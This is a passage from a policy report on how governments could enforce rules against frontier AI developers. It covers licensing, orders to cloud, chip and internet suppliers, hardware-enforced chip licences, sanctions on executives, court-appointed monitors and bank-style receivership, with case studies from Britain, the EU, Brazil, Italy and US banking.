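Licensing can protect established companies from competition. A firm with thousands of employees can afford a long application more easily than a start-up can, which may be one reason why some leading developers have supported the idea. One 2024 Senate bill on extreme AI risks stated that new requirements should not "bar new entrants". Investors founded more than 100 new US banks a year on average between 1990 and 2008, but only seven in total from 2009 to 2013. Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated that low interest rates and weak demand would have caused at least three-quarters of that fall without any change in regulation, although banking is often given as a warning against licensing. The danger to competition is greater under a low threshold such as ControlAI's than under one that covers only companies able to spend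 $1 billion on training, which can also afford lawyers.

Slow approval is a more serious problem for AI than for medicines. The FDA's standard target for reviewing a new type of drug is ten months from accepting the application, and a frontier model may be out of date by then. Congress could set a short deadline, but it would have to decide what happens if the regulator misses it. Automatic approval would bring back the rule that nearly let thalidomide through, and would reward developers for submitting applications too complicated to review in time. Giving the regulator more money for reviewers is probably a better answer. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that fund FDA reviewers, and reviews have become much faster. Even with the money, an AI regulator might struggle to hire enough good testers.

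A government can also use licences to reward friends and punish critics. In September 2025 the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters, suggested that television stations could face consequences for showing the comedian Jimmy Kimmel. The ABC network suspended Kimmel's programme within hours, before the agency had made any decision that a court could review. A statute can reduce this risk by requiring published criteria, written reasons and quick access to a judge. But it cannot easily stop an official from making threats, and a company that needs the official's approval every few months will be reluctant to complain.

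In the United States, licensing also raises a free-speech problem, because courts are very suspicious of any rule that requires government permission before publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that the censor must quickly either grant permission or go to court and prove that the film is unprotected. If judges treated releasing a model as publishing, this rule would remove the features that make a licence effective, because the government would again have to prove its case and be the one disadvantaged by delay.

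Whether judges would do so is unsettled. Appeals courts have treated computer code as speech, but they allow more regulation of what code does than of what it expresses. In 2025, at an early stage of a case about a chatbot, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. A licence aimed at a model's ability to break into computers would probably be easier to defend than one aimed at its output about politics. Requiring a licence to publish model weights would be a harder case than requiring one to sell access to a service.

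Vague thresholds make all of these problems worse. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit any system with a "precursor" trait, one that "could lead to" superintelligence, such as the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill's own sponsors said today's models can automate such research, so the bill would apparently ban models already in use. It would punish reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Supporters of licensing can reply that a vague standard does less harm when a company can ask the regulator for a decision before acting. That is a fair answer for a charter, but it doesn't help an engineer who faces prison for misjudging whether a trait "could lead to" superintelligence.

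### Licensing the company or the model

Many of these thresholds depend on how much computing a developer used to train a model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should instead apply to companies, such as those that spend more than a certain amount a year on AI research. It cites OpenAI's o1-mini, a small 2024 model that outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding but almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Models like this improve when they use more computing on each answer, which a training threshold does not count.

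Measuring training compute can also lead to disputes. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count compute used to generate artificial training data or to run an experiment that failed. A company close to the limit could choose the answers that kept its model under the limit. Annual spending is easier to check, and only five to ten American firms were developing frontier AI when Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote.

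Their proposal concerns which companies a law should cover, and they do not endorse licensing. But a licence for the whole company would suit frontier AI in some ways. It could cover internal use, security and the handling of secret research, which approval of a single product would miss, and it would not require a new application for every model. Representative Pramila Jayapal is proposing something of this kind. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework that would license AI companies, separate them from the big technology platforms and put union and public-interest representatives on their boards. In The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), Jayapal supports her case by citing the death of a 19-year-old who had asked ChatGPT for advice about drugs, so her charter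 is aimed at everyday harms as well as catastrophes.

A spending threshold would miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by training it on a larger model's answers. Revoking a company licence can also be too drastic, as it can be for a major utility. If a regulator revoked a developer's licence over one faulty model, every customer of the developer's other models would be cut off too.

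Aviation avoids this problem by using both kinds of permission. The FAA certifies each aircraft design and separately certifies each airline, so it could ground the 737 MAX while airlines kept flying their other aircraft. Under a similar AI law, the regulator could license the company and suspend its permission to use or sell a single model. The company would keep most of its income during the suspension, which would make the regulator more willing to act but put less pressure on the company to give in.

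## Orders to cloud providers, internet providers and other third parties

A developer willing to break the law can keep selling a model after losing its licence. A third-party order can stop the sales by requiring a supplier, such as a cloud provider, to cut off the developer. The order's effect depends on which supplier receives it.

### What a frontier developer needs from others

| What the developer needs | Who controls it | How soon cutting it off would hurt | What would keep running |
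|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Mainly Nvidia, which designs them, and TSMC in Taiwan, which makes them | Months or longer | Everything on chips already installed |
| Cloud computing | Companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle | Minutes to hours | Models in the developer's own data centres or with another provider |
| Electricity | Utilities and grid operators | As soon as backup power runs out | Sites with their own generators |
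| Payments | Banks, card networks and payment processors | Days to weeks, as subscriptions fail to renew | Free services and internal use |
| App stores | Apple and Google | New downloads stop within days | Installed apps, websites and business customers |
| Internet access | Internet providers in each country | Hours to days | Service abroad, users who disguise their location, and internal use |

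Blocking payments, app stores or internet access affects customers, but the developer's own staff could keep using the model. To stop internal use, a regulator would have to cut off the developer's computing power or electricity.

In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon acted without a government order and stopped hosting the social network Parler. Parler went offline little more than a day after Amazon notified it, and took about five weeks to return with another host. A frontier developer would probably need longer, because few companies can supply tens of thousands of advanced chips at short notice.

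Withholding new chips or data centres does more to slow the development of future models than to stop one that is already running. For example, Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would ban the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. The ban would put pressure on the whole industry, but it would not help a regulator stop a particular model already in operation.

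### Britain's business disruption measures

The UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* contains a fairly complete set of third-party orders, which it calls business disruption measures. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act against online services that fail to protect users from illegal or harmful content, but it must ask a court to issue these orders.

Ofcom must first show that the service has broken a requirement and that the breach is continuing. Usually it must also show that the service has disobeyed a formal decision, or would be likely to disobey one. If the risk to people in the UK is serious enough, Ofcom can go to court without issuing a decision first.

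The court can then make a service restriction order. The order requires other companies to withdraw services that help the offending service operate, such as processing payments or supplying advertisements, and can require them to end existing contracts. Search engines may have to stop displaying the service in their results.

If that order is not enough to prevent significant harm, or would not be, section 146 of the Act allows a court to make an access restriction order against internet providers and app stores. For both kinds of order, the judge must consider whether the order is proportionate and how it affects the suppliers and users, and must set an expiry date. A minister told Parliament in an April 2026 written answer, *Internet* (2026), that Ofcom's powers also include "fast tracked" interim orders.

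Ofcom came close to using these powers against an online suicide forum reportedly linked to more than 130 deaths in the UK. It began investigating in 2025, decided in May 2026 that the forum had broken the law, and fined the American provider £950,000. The provider had until 28 May to report how it had complied, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into an online suicide discussion forum*. Ofcom also began preparing a court application. It had previously threatened to take that step against the message board 4chan, according to Linklaters' *The UK's Online Safety Act heats up* (2026).

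The forum then improved its geoblock, which turns away visitors with UK internet addresses but had still let registered users log in. Ofcom (2026) announced on 20 July that the forum was now inaccessible to "the vast majority" of UK users, but gave no percentage. People could still reach it by using a virtual private network (VPN) to disguise their location. Because the breach had ended, there were no longer grounds for a court order.

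The provider had not paid its fine by the deadline of 12 June, but Ofcom could not ask for a block on that ground alone, because section 144 also requires the breach to be continuing. Ofcom considered asking for a conditional order that would take effect automatically if the forum removed its geoblock, but found that the Act does not allow one. If the forum removes the geoblock, Ofcom will have to apply to the court then.

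The threat of an order had some effect, since the forum closed the gap after Ofcom announced that it was preparing an application. Major search engines also removed links to the forum without an order. Still, *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026) reports that supporters of the Act complain that its enforcement is a paper tiger. Ofcom attributes the slow pace partly to its duties to consult, gather robust evidence and hear from companies before it decides.

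A frontier developer could use a geoblock in the same way, but it would protect the public less. Blocking British users from a suicide forum protects most of the people the Act is meant to protect, whereas in the power-grid dispute an attacker could still use the model from another country to attack a British power grid.

### Whether the British orders cover AI

Ofcom can already act when an AI model is part of a social network. In January 2026 it was investigating whether X had properly assessed the risks of the image-editing features in its Grok chatbot. Officials said they could ask a court to block X, but stressed how much they would have to establish first (Figueiredo, 2026, *Grok ban remains on table, but UK regulator warns of 'high bar'*).

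Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* explains that a chatbot can fall outside the Act if users interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it does not generate pornography. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers close this gap with regulations. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes the aim as reducing the risks from illegal AI-generated content. Such regulations would be poorly suited to a model that might help somebody attack a power grid, at least until it produced something illegal.

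If ministers extended the Act to a developer's chatbot, a court could probably order the developer's cloud provider to withdraw its services. The Act's examples of supporting services do not include hosting, but its definition covers any service that "facilitates" the regulated service, directly or indirectly, even from abroad. But the court would have to limit the order to UK users as far as possible. A cloud provider cannot easily switch off a machine for UK users alone, so a judge would probably prefer to order internet providers to block the chatbot.

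### The last resort in the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the EU law under which the Commission fined X, also allows a court to restrict access to a platform temporarily. Before requesting this, the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base must have exhausted its other powers, and the breach must still be causing serious harm. The regulator must then require the platform's managers to adopt a plan to end the breach. It can go to court only if they fail to do so and the breach involves a crime that threatens people's lives or safety.

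Before going to court, the regulator must give interested parties at least two weeks to comment. Each restriction lasts four weeks, and the court can allow a limited number of extensions. The Commission can ask the national regulator to start this process against the largest platforms. No court appears to have ordered such a restriction.

These conditions help prevent abuse of the power, but they also make it hard to use in an emergency. In the power-grid dispute, a regulator might not be able to go to court until the model had contributed to a crime, and it is unclear whether the Act applies to a chatbot.

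### Brazil's block of X

Brazil's Supreme Court used several third-party orders against X in 2024. Justice Alexandre de Moraes had ordered the company to suspend accounts he was investigating for spreading disinformation and attacking democratic institutions. X's owner, Elon Musk, called the orders censorship and refused to carry them out. On 17 August X closed its Brazilian office, saying that Moraes had threatened to arrest its legal representative.

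Moraes gave X 24 hours to name a new representative, which Brazilian law requires of foreign companies. When it refused, he ordered a nationwide block on 30 August. The telecommunications regulator passed the order on to the country's more than 20,000 internet providers. Anybody who used a VPN to reach X faced a fine of 50,000 reais (roughly $9,000) a day. Moraes had also told Apple and Google to remove VPN apps from their stores, but withdrew that instruction within hours.

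Moraes froze Starlink's Brazilian bank accounts to secure X's unpaid fines. Starlink, which had about 250,000 customers in Brazil, was the satellite internet business of SpaceX, which Musk also controlled. Starlink first refused to block X, then agreed to do so on 3 September. Ten days later the court took 18.35 million reais, about $3.3 million, from X's and Starlink's accounts and released the rest.

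The block seems to have kept many people away. X's rival Bluesky gained more than two million users in about a week, most of them Brazilian. But on 18 September X became available to many people again after moving its traffic to servers run by Cloudflare, which also serves many other websites. Internet providers could not block the new addresses without blocking those sites too, until Cloudflare helped separate X's traffic. Moraes responded with a further fine of 5 million reais a day.

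X then named a representative, suspended the accounts and paid the remaining fines, which brought the total to about 28.6 million reais (just over $5 million). Moraes lifted the block on 8 October, after 39 days. The fines alone would hardly have mattered to Musk, but X was also losing a market of more than 20 million users and the court was taking money from another of his companies, so it is hard to know which pressure changed his mind.

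Brazil's block of X suggests that governments can make a foreign technology company obey. But a frontier developer might not need Brazilian users as much as X did. A developer that earned most of its revenue elsewhere could have accepted the block and stayed out of the country.

### Italy and the DeepSeek app

On 28 January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot became popular worldwide, Italy's data protection authority asked the company what personal data it collected and where it stored that data. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data immediately.

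The authority sent this order to DeepSeek, not to the app stores or internet providers. People who had already downloaded the app could still use it, and many could still reach the chatbot through its website. Removing an app therefore mostly keeps out new users, at least until the company changes its servers or an internet provider blocks access to them. DeepSeek had also published the model's weights, so other companies could offer it.

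In June 2025, after DeepSeek declined a request to withdraw its app, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act. The two companies had to review the report but were free to reject it.

### Ordering a data centre to stop

No statute written for AI clearly lets a regulator order a cloud provider to stop serving a developer. The EU's product-safety rules come closest, and the AI Office can use the powers in them against some AI products. If a product presents a serious risk and nothing else works, an authority can require online service providers to restrict access to the website or app through which people get it. These rules were written mainly with online shops in mind, and such an order would not stop the developer from using the product internally.

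Governments can also use sanctions, which forbid companies under their jurisdiction from dealing with a named person or business. In July 2025 the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft, although an American company, cut off Nayara's email and other services within days. It restored them about a week later, after Nayara went to court in Delhi. The US government could use sanctions to cut a foreign developer off from American cloud providers. Its main sanctions statute is poorly suited to use against an American developer, however, because it requires a foreign interest in the property or transaction.

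Perez proposes giving governments emergency authority to order a stop at the infrastructure level. He also proposes a duty to maintain the ability to halt an AI agent at every point where somebody could do so. The agent may be using several companies' systems at once, so cutting off its access to one could leave the rest of its activity running.

British legislators have drafted a similar measure as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill would extend existing cyber-security rules to data centres (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting)*, 2026). It would also let ministers give directions for national security purposes (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, June 2026 debate).

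The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed the first version of the amendment, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), with support from Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs among others. The House of Commons did not add it to the bill. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, then proposed a revised version in the House of Lords, listed in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) for August.

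Under the Lords version, ministers could make regulations allowing the Secretary of State to shut down a data centre or a widely used AI system. Data centre operators and AI providers would have to install the equipment needed to carry out an order, keep a secure line open to the government and practise for emergencies. They would also have to report on the incident and prevent a recurrence before restarting. Breaking these rules could lead to two years in prison.

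Officials could also close premises and turn systems off themselves if they reasonably believed somebody was breaking the rules or might be about to. This is the strongest part of the proposal, because neither the developer nor its supplier would have to cooperate. The Secretary of State would have to report to Parliament within seven days of ordering a shutdown. After officials intervened directly, the company could ask the High Court to cancel the requirements or award compensation.

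Lord Clement-Jones's version in the Lords would cover developers' internal use of AI better than Sobel's. Sobel's emergency power applies only to AI systems available to many people in the UK or to essential services. The Lords version would also cover a system operating from a data centre, so the Secretary of State could shut down the data centre even if the developer had never released the model.

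Both versions require an AI system to have caused or contributed to an actual compromise of important computer networks, so the testers' warning in the power-grid dispute would not be enough. Britain could shut down only the data centres on its territory, and it has no frontier developer of its own.

Neither House bill in the United States contains an order specifically for suppliers, but both might apply to some of them. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act covers companies that operate a model and offer it to others through a hosted service. A cloud company that sells access to another developer's model might therefore receive an order, but one that only rents out machines probably would not. The FRONTIER Act also binds those who knowingly help a developer, so a cloud provider that kept running a halted model after learning of the order would run a serious risk of violating it.

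### Chips that need a renewable licence

A regulator might not need a cloud provider's help if AI chips stopped working without the regulator's approval. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design, FlexHEG, that could do this. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder, commissioned the work.

Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that can inspect all the data going in and out. This guarantee processor could block certain computations, such as very large training runs, unless the user had a valid licence. It could also stop the chip from working unless somebody installed a software update regularly, for example every three months. If anyone tampered with the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic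 fuses.

Delay would hurt the developer, as it would with an expiring licence on paper, but the chips would also physically stop internal use. With renewals every three months, however, a regulator that decided to stop a model on a random day would wait six weeks on average for the chips to shut down. A shorter interval would help in an emergency, but a fault at the regulator would then stop legitimate work sooner.

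No frontier chip on sale is known to give a regulator this control. Chips can already encrypt the data they process and prove some facts about how their owner has configured them, a technique called confidential computing. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues reported that Nvidia's version did not yet work for jobs spread across several chips, which include frontier training. After Chinese officials questioned Nvidia about hidden controls in July 2025, the company replied that its chips had no kill switches and should not have any.

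The FlexHEG proposal expresses confidence that some version of the device is feasible, but acknowledges that several technical problems remain and that early versions may be less secure. The enclosure would have to withstand attacks by governments, and every country relying on it would need to trust the factories that make it. Developers could keep using their existing chips without the device for years. A limit on the size of a computation also works better for training than for everyday use, because thousands of chips processing separate queries do not look like one large job.

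Anyone who controlled the licences, or stole the keys, could stop a large part of the economy. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a group of countries could share control, so that none could change the rules alone. That would reduce the danger of abuse, but a regulator facing an emergency would need foreign governments to agree.

### Suppliers that would rather not cooperate

Third-party orders are least useful against a developer that supplies itself. Google, for example, designs AI chips, owns data centres and a cloud business, and runs one of the two main app stores. Ordering its cloud division to cut off its AI division would amount to ordering Google itself to stop. Internet providers could still block Google's public products. Only a power company could interrupt its internal use of AI from outside, and some data centres generate their own electricity.

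Other suppliers have invested in the developers they serve. Microsoft owns a large part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic. A supplier that disconnected its developer would lose rental income and reduce the value of its investment. Yet Amazon alerted the US government to the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, so a supplier with a stake does not always protect the developer. A supplier gives up much less, however, by passing on a warning than by shutting down a major customer.

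Most governments would also be giving orders to foreign companies. The large American cloud providers have offices and data centres in Britain and the EU, so they would probably obey an order about machines there. They would be more likely to resist an order about machines in Virginia, possibly with the US government's support. Smith notes that American politicians already accuse British and EU online safety laws of reaching too far abroad.

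### Cutting off the wrong people

Blocks often affect lawful services. In October 2024, Italy's system for blocking pirated sports broadcasts cut off Google Drive for several hours. Disconnecting a developer's cloud account would have wider effects, because every hospital, bank or software company using its models would lose them without warning. A regulator could reduce the harm by ordering the cloud provider to stop only one model, if the provider can tell the developer's models apart.

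Governments can also misuse their power over suppliers to punish a company they dislike. After the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Taken literally, the ban would have covered Amazon and Google, which provide Anthropic's computing. Anthropic replied that the law behind the label covered only work under defence contracts.

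A supplier has little reason to spend money defending a customer's rights in court, so it may give in to an official who has no legal power to issue an order. The developer then loses the service and has no order to appeal. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), a suit filed six years earlier, the gun-rights group alleged that New York's financial regulator had pressed banks and insurers to drop it because of its political views. The US Supreme Court held unanimously that such coercion would violate the First Amendment.

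## Sanctions on executives and taking control of the firm

Third-party orders do little against a developer that owns its data centres, but the company still depends on the people who run it. A government can punish or replace those people.

A company pays a fine with its shareholders' money, often after the managers who chose to break the rule have left. Nobody else can serve a manager's prison sentence or industry ban, but an employer could reimburse a manager's fine. US banking rules therefore forbid banks from doing this, and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) does not allow firms to insure against its fines.

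### Banning people from banking

Section 8(e) of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act lets US regulators remove people from a bank and ban them from the industry. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks. According to the FDIC's *Removal, Prohibition, and Suspension Actions* (2022), it must prove three things:

- misconduct, such as breaking a law or a final order, or an unsafe banking practice;
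- an effect, such as a probable loss to the bank or a gain for the person;
- culpability, meaning dishonesty or a wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety.

The person can contest the charges at a hearing, where the FDIC must show that they are more likely than not true. An order that follows a hearing usually takes effect 30 days later, which gives the person time to go to court. If someone is an immediate threat to the bank, the FDIC can suspend them as soon as it serves the papers. The agency can still bring a case against someone who resigns, for up to six years after they leave. Anyone who knowingly breaks a ban can go to prison for up to five years.

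A banned person also may not vote for a bank's directors. An AI law would need a similar rule, because some developers have a dominant owner. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so if a regulator removed him as chief executive, he could still choose his successor.

Regulators use these bans regularly. The FDIC brought 36 removal and prohibition actions in 2025, 32 of them by consent, according to its annual report, reproduced in GAO's *Financial Audit* (2026). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) lists another 40 for fiscal 2025 in its *Key Data & Statistics*. But many of those banned are employees who stole or lied. All five of the OCC's bans in September 2025 were for fraud, theft or misappropriation, and two concerned Wells Fargo employees who took more than $40,000 from cash machines, according to GRC Report's *OCC's September Enforcement Actions Put the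 Spotlight on Bank Staff Misconduct* (2025). Regulators also ban chief executives. In June 2026 the OCC barred the former head of a small Oklahoma bank, according to RegReport's *OCC bars 2 from banking work; terminates 3 previous orders of enforcement* (2026).

Bans on the heads of large banks are rarer and slower. John Stumpf resigned as chief executive of Wells Fargo in October 2016, after staff opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, but the OCC banned him only in January 2020. So in a dispute over a running AI model, the power to suspend executives immediately would matter more than the power to ban them. A ban would also be easier to evade in AI than in banking, where regulators have a list of every insured bank. A banned AI executive could advise a start-up that no regulator supervises.

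### Duties attached to named managers

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators struggled to show which executive was responsible for a bank's failures. The Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016, makes firms settle this in advance. Regulators must approve each person who takes a senior post, and the firm must file a statement of what that person is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in that person's area, the regulator can fine or ban the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament had planned to make managers prove they had taken such steps, but moved the burden of proof to the regulator before the regime began.

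Fines for failing in these duties have been rare and fairly small. In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, fined the bank's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 in 2023. It found that he had not done enough to check that TSB's main supplier was ready.

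The regime may work mostly by making managers more careful. In the authority's own 2020 evaluation, about 95 percent of the firms surveyed said it had improved individual behaviour, though firms have a reason to tell their regulator this. Stronger evidence that personal exposure matters comes from nineteenth-century New England, where bankers could lose their own property if their bank failed. New marriage laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the change. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) found that banks run by men who married after the change borrowed more and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. This evidence covers only the risk of losing money, not the risk of losing a career or freedom.

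Under Britain's Online Safety Act, Ofcom can require a company to name a senior manager who is responsible for its answer to a demand for information. If the company ignores the demand or lies, a named manager who failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent this commits a crime and can go to prison for up to two years. Disobeying certain Ofcom decisions about children's safety is also a crime, and managers who agreed to the disobedience, or allowed it through neglect, can be guilty too. A similar rule on named managers would strengthen the EU AI Office's requests for information, which a developer can currently refuse at the risk of a fine.

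Duties like these assume that managers can foresee and control what their firm does. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that this assumption may become unworkable as firms let AI agents act without human approval. They cite an FCA review's warning that a regulator may be unable to identify anyone responsible for an AI's decision. This difficulty is much smaller when a regulator is judging whether a company obeyed an order, because people decide whether to obey. A statute could make one executive responsible for ensuring that the company can shut down each of its models and does so when ordered. The regulator would then not have to prove that the executive had foreseen what the model would do.

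### Criminal liability without proof of intent

American food and drug law can punish executives who did not know about a violation. In the early 1970s, inspectors found rodents in warehouses belonging to Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. They warned its president, John Park, but found rodents again at the Baltimore warehouse in March 1972. Park said he had delegated sanitation to people he trusted. A jury convicted him, and he was fined $250.

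In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld an executive's conviction. Under the Park doctrine, prosecutors must show that an executive had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so, but not that the executive intended it or knew of it. Executives can defend themselves by showing that they were powerless to prevent it. The maximum sentence is a year in prison, or three years for a repeat offence or one involving fraud.

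Prosecutors use the doctrine only occasionally. In 2015 a judge sentenced Jack and Peter DeCoster, who ran an Iowa egg company, to three months in jail each over a salmonella outbreak that made thousands of people ill. Prosecutors accepted that the men had not known the eggs were contaminated. Such cases may become rarer, because a May 2025 executive order by President Trump discourages prosecutions that do not require proof of intent. There is little direct evidence on whether the doctrine makes food or medicines safer.

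A Park-style rule would be most useful for regulating a developer's internal use of AI. Suppose the developer in the power-grid dispute withdraws its model from sale, but a research team keeps running it despite an order to stop. The chief executive could say nobody had told her about it. That might defeat a charge of wilful disobedience, but not one under the Park-style rule. The main danger is that executives who could go to prison for a subordinate's mistake have more reason to hide it. A defence for those who promptly report and correct a violation would reduce that danger.

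### AI laws that reach individuals

| Law or bill | Individuals it could punish | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act; California, New York and Illinois frontier AI laws | None specifically; fines are for developers | No prison term or industry ban | Enacted |
| US export control statute | Anyone who wilfully breaks an order such as the June 2026 letter | 20 years in prison | In force |
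| China's Personal Information Protection Law | Managers directly responsible for serious misuse of personal data | 1 million yuan (about $140,000) and a temporary ban from senior posts | In force |
| FRONTIER Act | Anyone who wilfully breaks an emergency order or directs others to | 10 years in prison and $1 million per violation | Bill |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | People who build prohibited AI | 20 years in prison | Bill |
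| House of Lords amendment on data centres | People who break the shutdown rules | Two years in prison | Proposed |

China's data law covers AI developers that handle personal data, though it is not specific to AI. In 2022 the authorities fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan for data violations, and fined its chief executive and president 1 million yuan each.

The FRONTIER Act's criminal clause is well suited to a developer that defies a stop order. The U.S. House text covers anyone who wilfully "directs, induces, or procures" a violation, so a chief executive who told engineers to keep a model running could go to prison. The engineers could too, because the order would bind anyone who knew of it and helped violate it. This would give them a strong personal reason to refuse, as a pilot has when the FAA grounds an aircraft. The bill also bars courts from re-examining a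 final order's validity in an enforcement case. An executive might therefore be unable to argue at a criminal trial that the Secretary of Commerce was wrong to issue the order, though a judge might find this unfair.

However, the clause covers only emergency orders. A manager who kept test results from the company's outside reviewer would not commit a crime under the bill, though the company could owe up to $1 million a day. Auditors would have to assess whether the developer had given named senior staff the power to carry out its safety plans. This requirement resembles the British statement of responsibilities, but the bill would not penalise those staff if they failed to carry out the plans.

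### Monitors and consent decrees

Regulators can also leave managers in place and put an outside monitor in the company to check on them. This often follows a lawsuit in which the company agrees to change its conduct and a judge turns the agreement into a court order, called a consent decree. Violating the decree is contempt of court. The decree may appoint the monitor, who interviews staff, reads documents and reports to the court or the agency for several years.

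A company can resist a monitor, as Apple did. In 2013 a federal judge found that Apple had conspired with publishers to raise the price of e-books, and she appointed Michael Bromwich to monitor its compliance with competition law for two years. Apple objected to his fees and his requests to interview executives, and asked the courts to stop him. It lost, but he complained repeatedly about the company's lack of cooperation. The Justice Department did not ask to extend his term, because it thought Apple's compliance programme had improved.

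A settlement can also impose duties on executives personally. When Facebook settled with the Federal Trade Commission in 2019, it agreed that Zuckerberg would certify every quarter that the company was following its new privacy programme. A false certificate would expose him to civil and criminal penalties. A settlement with an AI developer could similarly have its chief executive certify that a halted model was not running anywhere, which would make ignorance a weaker excuse.

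Brandon Garrett found monitors in about a quarter of the agreements in which US prosecutors hold off charging a company in return for reforms (*Too Big to Jail*, 2014). Their effect is hard to measure, but an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that it matters who chooses and pays monitors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) compared auditors hired by factories with auditors whom the researchers assigned at random, paid from a central fund and sometimes checked. The assigned auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

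A monitor could discover that a developer was still using a halted model internally, but would normally have no power to turn it off. A company that thinks it can win in court may also refuse to sign a consent decree.

### When regulators must take over a bank

Receivership goes further, because an official takes over running the company. American regulators regularly did this too late during the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, letting insolvent lenders keep operating while their losses grew. In 1991 Congress responded with prompt corrective action, a set of steps that regulators must take as a bank's capital (roughly, its assets minus its debts) falls. The table uses the simplest measure, capital as a share of assets, though banks must also meet ratios that adjust for risk.

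| Category | Capital as a share of assets | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | No special restrictions |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% to 5% | Limits on some kinds of deposit |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | A plan to rebuild capital, normally within 45 days; limits on growth and dividends |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | Further measures, such as a forced sale of shares or the dismissal of executives |
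| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less, on a stricter measure of capital | An official takeover within 90 days, unless regulators decide that something else would work better |

How often regulators take over banks depends on the economy. In the United States, 157 banks failed in 2010 and two failed in 2025. The OCC issued no prompt corrective action directives in fiscal 2025.

Capital ratios give late warnings, because a bank may not record a loss until long after it made the bad loan. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed bank failures from the financial crisis. It found that every bank that failed after going through prompt corrective action cost the insurance fund money. Those losses, as a share of assets, were similar to the losses from banks that failed without going through it. GAO recommended adding other warning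 signs to the capital ratios.

### Silicon Valley Bank's first weekend in receivership

When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, regulators still classed it as well capitalised, because its ratios left out large losses on bonds it had not sold. The immediate cause was a run. On Thursday 9 March, customers tried to withdraw $42 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *SVB's New Owner, the FDIC, Gives Workers 45 Days of Employment*.

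On Friday, California's bank regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank and appointed the FDIC as receiver. Under federal law, a receiver takes over the powers of the bank's shareholders, directors and officers. Late that day, the FDIC emailed staff an offer of 45 days' work at one and a half times their salary, according to Reuters' *Silicon Valley Bank staff offered 45 days of work at 1.5 times* (2023). The bank had 8,528 employees at the end of 2022. An FDIC spokesperson told BNN Bloomberg that such offers are "one of the first things we do".

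By Monday morning, the FDIC (2023) had moved all the deposits and nearly all the assets into a new "bridge bank" under a board that it appointed. It had removed the senior managers and named Tim Mayopoulos, a former head of the mortgage company Fannie Mae, as chief executive. The bank opened that morning with cash machines, cheques and online banking working as before. In a letter to banks the next day, the FDIC (2023) said that suppliers were legally required to keep performing their contracts.

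The FDIC's control did not extend to the bank's British subsidiary or its parent company. The Bank of England sold the subsidiary to HSBC for £1 that same Monday, and the parent company filed for bankruptcy on 17 March, a week after the bank closed.

Receivers can also sue the people responsible. In January 2025 the FDIC sued 17 of the bank's former executives and directors for mismanagement. The FDIC recovered $106 million in 2025 from claims against directors, accountants and other professionals connected with failed banks, and spent $54 million pursuing those claims, according to its *2025 Professional Liability Program Annual Report*.

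### What a receiver for an AI developer would need

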